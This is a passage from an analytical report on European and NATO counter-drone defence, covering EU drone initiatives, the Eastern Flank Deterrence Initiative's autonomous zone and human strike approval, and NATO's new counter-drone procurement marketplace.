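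A sister project, Eastern Flank Watch, kept the focus on the east. Finland and Poland lead it, and it combines drone defence with electronic warfare, surveillance and maritime security. Lithuania's defence minister, Dovilė Šakalienė, said of the number of project names, "I wish we'd have as much money."

Other critics thought the whole idea was mistaken. One expert cited by Clapp called the wall a largely symbolic defence, meant to reassure worried voters, and preferred to help Ukraine strike deeper into Russia. Such strikes might reduce the number of drones Russia can launch, but people in Galați would still need protection from those that stray. Fabrice Pothier of the consultancy Rasmussen Global wanted something more modular, a "Dronetex" named after the EU's border agency, Frontex. The sceptics have won on the wall itself. Franke found no plans for a continuous line along the roughly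 4,000 km from Finland to Romania.

The EDDI's first deadline is weeks away. The Commission promised "initial capacity" by the end of 2026 and a complete system by the end of 2027. According to the Brussels Times' *European Commission wants drone defence system by end of 2027*, the system should be able to detect drones by the first date and intercept them by the second. The EU looks unlikely to meet even the detection deadline on any ordinary reading of the promise. In March it turned down a Baltic group's request for funding without giving a reason. In June, eastern members were still asking the Commission to activate the scheme, according to Libertad Digital's *Los países del flanco Este de la UE piden activar la iniciativa* (2026). In July, Franke judged the EU's drone defences "largely missing in action", although Kubilius repeated the deadline that month.

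The Commission could still declare success by counting what members have bought for themselves. In January Poland signed a €3.5 billion contract, partly funded by EU loans, for a counter-drone system called SAN. It will have 52 firing platoons, and Poland expects the first part of the system to work by the end of the year. Franke thinks Brussels should lend to states that are building defences, push those that are not, and save six countries from separately testing the same jammers. She also warns against adding migration control and crime fighting to the project. That seems right, because radars placed to detect smugglers may be in the wrong place to detect Shaheds.

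Another question is who would give orders. European Security & Defence asks which country would handle an interception once the network had identified a hostile drone. The EU has not answered publicly, and the lack of an answer would become obvious if a drone crossed two borders in ten minutes.

### A zone without soldiers

The EFDI is the most ambitious of the three projects. Its main purpose is to stop an invasion, though it is also meant to shoot down stray drones. General Christopher Donahue, the US Army's commander in Europe, announced it in July 2025, before the drones entered Poland, as the Eastern Flank Deterrence *Line*. The name invited comparisons with the Maginot Line, the costly French fortifications of the 1930s that failed to stop the German invasion. Supporters replied that the project was a data network and "not a physical barrier", in the words of an article posted by the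 Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. Planners have since changed "Line" to "Initiative".

*Engineering and Constructing NATO's Technology-Forward Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Sawser, 2026), a slide deck from the US Army's engineers in Europe, describes how the parts would work together on the ground. Microphones, ground sensors and long-range drones, some covering areas up to about 300 km away, would detect a Russian force as it assembled. As it advanced, the force would enter an "autonomous zone" about 30 km deep, with machines but no allied soldiers. Drones would lay mines there and robot bulldozers would dig anti-tank ditches. Jammers would cut the attackers' communications, and containers placed in advance would launch cheap munitions and decoys. Allied brigades behind the zone would destroy whatever got through and then counter-attack.

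*NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around 'autonomous zone'* (Ruitenberg, 2026) quotes Brigadier Chris Gent of NATO's land command as saying, "It's all about machines taking the risk." Gent pointed to press reports that Ukraine had captured a position in April using only uncrewed systems.

The concept text published by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance ties the zone to the lines NATO has decided an enemy must not cross, and would extend it eastwards before a crisis if governments gave permission. A strip 30 km deep would be awkward in places such as Narva, an Estonian city on the Russian border, where it would contain tens of thousands of people. The planners also expect Russia to build a similar zone, which NATO's troops would have to break through to retake lost ground.

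Software connects all this. A "data backbone" is meant to let sensors in one country trigger weapons, jammers and other defences in another, according to Gent. Commanders would see the combined picture in Maven, an American system that uses AI to sort battlefield data. *Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the US Army's V Corps is also testing a language model in an artillery battalion to find blind spots in its plans.

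Getting 32 countries' equipment to exchange data may be harder than any of the AI. Major Ben Johnston, a British planner with the US air defenders, said that "Joint is hard, multinational is much harder" in *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Watkins, 2026). He was using "joint" to mean one country's army, navy and air force working together.

### Who approves the shot

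Officials say a human operator will approve every strike. In TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* (August 2026), Major Ben Schiff of the US Army, who manages the data backbone, said the drones would fly themselves because "we don't have a million pilots", but "the humans are deciding what the drone does".

A person can look at a picture of one tank and approve the strike in far less than the three to five minutes between detection and strike. The difficulty is the number of targets. A diagram in Sawser's slides, covering a division and the units below it, assigns more than 2,600 targets, including tanks, guns and command posts. At one minute each, one officer would need 44 hours to approve them. A headquarters can divide the work among several officers, but under pressure they will mostly be confirming a list that software drew up, with little time to question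 it.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists six principles of responsible use. Two of them require that humans remain answerable for what an AI system does and be able to disengage it if it misbehaves, but neither requires a human decision before each shot. Schiff's rule is therefore stricter than the principles, and governments could relax it without breaking them. Nations already give different permissions for autonomous sensors to fire weapons, which Gent named as one of the remaining hurdles. If a Lithuanian sensor finds a target for a Polish launcher, for example, someone has to decide which country's rules apply.

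Shooting at drones in peacetime raises a milder version of the problem because nobody is on board, but it can still endanger people below or a civilian aircraft that the software has mistaken for a drone. Grynkewich has said that commanders must consider "what's underneath it when we shoot it down". A computer with a good map could help with that, but the government of the country below will probably still want a person to be accountable for the decision.

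### From trials to 2027

NATO has tested parts of the EFDI separately. German troops used ground robots and counter-drone equipment together in Lithuania in September 2025, a December trial in Finland focused on connections, and Latvian soldiers linked sensors to weapons at a national level in May 2026. Gent said in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* (Rozouvan, 2026) that the alliance next wanted at least two countries to pass targeting data across a border over the backbone by the end of 2026.

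Interceptor drones are further along. In November 2025, 20 soldiers from Poland, Romania and the United States finished a 20-day course at Lipa in Poland by destroying a jet-powered drone in a live-fire demonstration. Most had never worked with military drones before, and all trained as instructors so that they could teach others back home.

Brigadier General François d'Eimar de Jabrun told a conference in Wiesbaden on 3 December 2026 that NATO's land command was aiming for an initial capability in the counter-drone part of the plan in 2027 (Adamowski, 2026, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*). Eight countries form the first group. *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* (Teige, 2026) names Latvia as one of them and adds that developers have completed a milestone on the common platform. There is no public date yet for individual sites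 in Latvia. The 2027 target does not cover the autonomous zone, with its robots and minefields.

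## How the lessons change what NATO members buy

Member states' usual process for buying such equipment together is slow. Governments first agree on a common list of requirements, then invite companies to bid for a single product that meets it. This works for a frigate that will serve for 30 years but works badly for drones, because tactics in Ukraine changed every two to three weeks between 2023 and 2025, according to NATO. Claudio Palestini, NATO's head of innovation and technology adoption, told a conference in 2026 that the alliance sometimes awards a contract and then finds that it is based on "requirements that are perhaps obsolete", AFCEA reported.

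### Starting from the problem

NATO leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their June 2025 summit in The Hague. It commits members to bringing new technology into service within 24 months "in general", wording that allows exceptions.

For counter-drone systems, the plan reverses the usual order of procurement. NATO describes a situation that troops face, asks companies which existing products can handle it, tests those products, and signs contracts in advance so that any member can buy them. Palestini told Defense News and other reporters that this is how people buy phones and laptops.

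NATO started with nine "use cases", which combine three jobs (defending a point, an area or a border) with three kinds of equipment (fixed, transportable and fully mobile). It planned to list 18 systems, two for each use case: the best value for money and the cheapest that met the technical standard.

The final catalogue describes the jobs more precisely and adds a fourth. A point is a single small site, such as a command post. An area is up to 3 km across, a border segment is 20 km long, and a convoy is up to 300 m long and moves at up to 50 km/h. Covering the roughly 4,000 km from Finland to Romania would take 200 border segments.

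### Ranges and badges

Companies can test their products at six "innovation ranges", in Latvia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands. Observers from another range should attend each test, so that a pass in Italy means the same as a pass in Latvia. Latvia's range at Sēlija is the busiest, with five campaigns planned for 2026. The first, in March, drew 17 companies, four of them Ukrainian. To save time, NATO is adapting a civilian European standard for testing counter-drone equipment instead of writing its own.

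A system that performs well can earn a NATO Innovation Badge. A NATO official told UK Defence Journal in May 2026 that the badge is an assurance from a trusted party that the system performs as described, "not a certification." It covers only the version that NATO tested. A company that changes its product significantly must have it tested again, and members were still negotiating what counts as significant. Requiring a new test for every software update would lead companies to stop updating or stop seeking badges, but if almost no updates required one, the products on sale would soon differ from the versions NATO tested.

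The official expected the first badges in September. Palestini had also planned to test the catalogue's systems against standard procedures that month, after choosing them. When the catalogue opened in November, NATO was still setting aside money for further tests.

### Drone Edge

NATO launched its Drone Edge initiative on 7 July 2026, at an industry forum during the Ankara summit. Members are investing more than $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years and will train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027, according to NATO (2026). Some outlets misreport the investment. The page summary of The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026) gives it as €40 billion by 2028, though the article itself is correct. Shephard's *Can NATO's CUAS marketplace turn urgent demand into deliveries?* gives the period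 as a decade.

NATO's text does not specify how much of the money is new. In remarks published by NATO (2026), Secretary General Mark Rutte said that allies "are investing" it, which could include money for contracts they had already signed. Poland's €3.5 billion SAN system, ordered six months before the summit, might count. Leaders used bolder wording in NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, where they announced a separate $50 billion in "new procurements". NCIA's *Tens of billions in new procurements revealed* says that Drone Edge will "significantly increase" counter-drone investment, but gives no starting level.

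Another reason to be careful with totals from Ankara is that defence companies had reportedly held back billions of dollars of deals for weeks so they could announce them there, according to Istanbul Policy Center's *Assessing Ankara* (2026).

Even if all of the $40 billion is new, it comes to about $8 billion a year, including whatever the United States spends. European members and Canada raised their core defence spending by more than $139 billion in 2025 alone, so members can afford the pledge. But because the pledge has no baseline, some of them may be able to meet it with spending they had already planned.

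The promise on operators has the same flaw, because an army with 100 trained operators could keep it by training 500, which would be too few for a war like Ukraine's. To provide training places, members will open NATO Flight Training Europe, a shared network of 16 centres in eight countries, to drone operators as well as aircrew.

### Nine months late

The counter-drone marketplace is the part of Drone Edge whose timeline outsiders can most easily check. NCIA, the alliance's IT agency, began work on it well before the summit and now runs it.

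| Plan as of | Bids due | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2 January 2026 | 30 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 16 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-May 2026 | "By the summer" |
| Outcome | | Launch on 5 November 2026 |

The earliest dates come from NCIA's *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2025). In December NCIA reissued the notice with later dates and no explanation.

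About half of the nine-month delay came from moving the deadline for bids. If the May deadline held, the other half came from judging the bids, which took NCIA nearly six months instead of the planned four weeks. Four weeks looks far too short in hindsight, since the December notice lists more than 80 prospective bidders and the agency has since spoken of close to 100 applicants. The workload probably explains much of that second half, though this is an inference. Still, NCIA went from first notice to launch in under 13 months, which is quick by NATO's standards.

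The catalogue opened with 16 systems, two fewer than planned, from Alta Ares, Axon, Northrop Grumman, OSL UK and Quantum Systems. Cazalet (2026) notes in *Procurement in one day* that NATO and NCIA did not say which products they had chosen. Members can order without holding their own tender. The contracts run for 18 months and fix the terms, but not how much anyone will buy.

Palestini told reporters in Riga that systems would arrive within 90 days of an order, and that a country could lease one for six months before deciding whether to buy it. Nobody had placed an order by 27 November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *A 2024 Startup Took Six of NATO's Sixteen Counter-Drone Lots* (2026), an article on an investment blog. Three weeks is too short to call this a failure, since even a system ordered on the first day would not be due until early February 2027.

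### Alta Ares, from contest to catalogue

Alta Ares, a French company founded in 2024, looks like the best evidence that NATO's new route works. It won the contest on glide bombs in March 2025, and its software then went into Ukrainian interceptors. In November 2026 it won six of the marketplace's 16 lots, more than any other company, according to *Une start-up française décroche plus de lots anti-drones à l'OTAN* (Boero, 2026). The count of six comes from the company, and NATO has not published a breakdown.

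But is it the same product all the way through? Probably not.

Alta Ares's contest entry, which JATEC summed up as path prediction, was software for detecting and identifying threats from images and sound. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Innovation to Counter Glide Bombs* (2025), the company had first developed it for reconnaissance in Ukraine and proposed using it to warn troops and to find targets for pre-emptive strikes. By July 2025 a partner company, Picogrid (2025), was introducing Alta Ares as a developer of guidance for interceptor drones. That fits Ukrinform's interview, which calls the software in the two Ukrainian interceptors, the Elf and the Bahnet, a guidance system.

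The company sells complete systems, with sensors, command software and a way to stop drones. Nexithon Technologies lists the company's range as GAMMA ISTAR for detection, CYCLOPS for command, Pixel Lock for steering an interceptor in its last seconds of flight, and two interceptors of its own. The contest entry sounds most like a predecessor of GAMMA ISTAR, and the software in Ukraine sounds like Pixel Lock.

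Alta Ares went from entering the contest to appearing in the catalogue in 19 months, adding new products and shifting its target from glide bombs to drones. Militarnyi's *NATO Competition for Countering Bombs With UMPK Kits Fails to Provide Solution* reports that the contest did not produce what NATO wanted. It's also hard to say how much credit NATO deserves, since the contest carried no direct funding and Alta Ares was already working in Ukraine when it entered. NATO did provide an early trial on a French range in front of potential buyers.

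### How Ukrainian companies get in

NATO meant the marketplace to spread Ukraine's lessons and modelled it partly on Brave1, the Ukrainian government's market and accelerator for defence technology. But Ukrainian companies do not seem able to sell in NATO's marketplace under their own names. NCIA sent its notice to the 32 members and asked their delegations to certify each bidder from their country. Ukraine has no such delegation, and the list of prospective bidders includes no company under Ukraine.

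Ukrainian technology can still reach NATO buyers through a partner. In August 2026 Alta Ares agreed to put its guidance and command software into the Bullet, an interceptor made by Ukraine's General Cherry. Germany is paying for Quantum Systems to deliver 15,000 Ukrainian-built Strela interceptors to Ukraine's National Guard. NATO has not named the products in its catalogue, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Polish or Estonian buyer could order the Bullet or the Strela from it.

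UNITE-Brave NATO, which the alliance and Ukraine announced in November 2025, pays companies to form such partnerships. DroneXL (2026) describes the rules of the first round, which is about counter-drone systems and air defence:

- NATO and Ukraine each put in €5 million.
- Only joint bids from a Ukrainian company and one from a NATO country qualify.
- Each project can receive up to €1 million, half from each side.
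- NATO's half may pay only for non-lethal technology.

The fund can cover ten projects if each receives the maximum award. The last rule is awkward for a competition about shooting things down, because NATO's money can pay for a radar or tracking software but presumably not for an interceptor's warhead. NCIA aimed to award the contracts by 29 May 2026, and the partners have outlined plans to expand the scheme to €50 million. These grants help companies develop products, but the companies still need governments to buy them.

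### Three catalogues

NCIA's marketplace has competition, some of it from inside NATO. The NATO Support and Procurement Agency, which buys equipment and supplies for members, has signed five framework contracts for tactical and deployable systems. Unmanned Airspace's *NATO procurement agency awards five C-UAS framework contracts* names the suppliers as Axon, BSS, DefSecIntel, JISR and CS Group. NCIA left portable and wearable equipment to the procurement agency, but both agencies offer deployable systems, and Axon is in both catalogues. A defence ministry would have to compare the two to know which serves it better.

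The one clear advantage of the procurement agency's version is that its systems share a command-and-control backbone, so a buyer can add another sensor or a jammer without replacing the software.

The US Army's marketplace is much larger. In September 2026 it awarded contracts to ten companies with a combined ceiling of more than $4 billion, which could rise to $7 billion, according to *Army awards counterdrone contracts worth more than $4B* (Williams, 2026). *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026) explains that the army had committed $50 million, about 1% of the total, and that the rest depended on Congress. Even that $50 million is far more than the €3.1 million NATO has set aside for its own catalogue. The army also requires suppliers to use an open architecture so that it can replace one company's part with another's, according to *Cheap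 drones caused costly damage during the Iran war* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Poland had committed to buying through the American marketplace by May, six months before NATO's opened. Asked about this, the NATO official told UK Defence Journal that the alliance still had to work out its own role there. The Drone Edge text treats NATO's marketplace as an addition to national ones, which is reasonable, because a country that needs jammers this winter should buy them wherever it can. But neighbours buying from three catalogues could end up with equipment that cannot exchange data.

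### Where fast buying can fail

The catalogue will become outdated. If tactics keep changing every two to three weeks, they will change 26 to 39 times during an 18-month contract. The catalogue may already have a gap, because companies had to bid by mid-May and Russia began launching jet-powered drones in large numbers in June and July. Some of the 16 systems may work against these drones, but NATO asked for bids before the drones were an urgent problem.

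NATO's answer is to hold regular new competitions and let companies retest improved versions. NCIA originally planned one-year contracts, with a new competition each year, because the threat changes so fast. It has since added six months, which may be realistic given how long the first competition took, but goes in the wrong direction. The rule against prototypes adds to the problem. It protects buyers from products that exist only on paper, but it also keeps out the newest products until an army has put them into service.

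NATO has done more on data sharing. NCIA wants every system to connect to others, and it cites SAPIENT, a NATO-recommended format for sharing sensor data, for mobile systems. NATO exercises in 2023 and 2024 tested more than 60 systems together, and NATO used the results in its requirements, according to C-UAS Hub's *How NATO joined forces with the counter-drone industry*. The LCI-X trials continue that work. A common format does not settle who should receive the data, and the official told UK Defence Journal that NATO had yet to decide whether to process local drone tracks on the spot or at a higher command, and where its responsibility ends and a member's begins.

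The first orders are also small. NCIA warns bidders in its notice that "there is no guarantee of any work through the framework contracts." It gives €3.1 million as the likely value of the first order, less than a thousandth of what Poland is paying for SAN. NATO intends this order for trials, so that cautious ministries can test a system before buying it. This is sensible, but a handful of trial leases will not persuade a small company to build a factory. Alta Ares is instead expanding through a partnership with the missile maker MBDA, and the two plan to produce several hundred interceptors a month from early 2027.

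National budgets are the hardest part for NATO to speed up, because it does not control them. In UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*, an official urged governments to set money aside for innovation and accept more risk when they buy. Rutte answered doubts about funding with "The money is there, and more is coming". That is surely true for some countries, but the marketplace only saves a ministry the months it would have spent on a tender. If parliament has not approved money for counter-drone systems in 2027, the ministry will have to wait for the next budget, however quickly the supplier can deliver.
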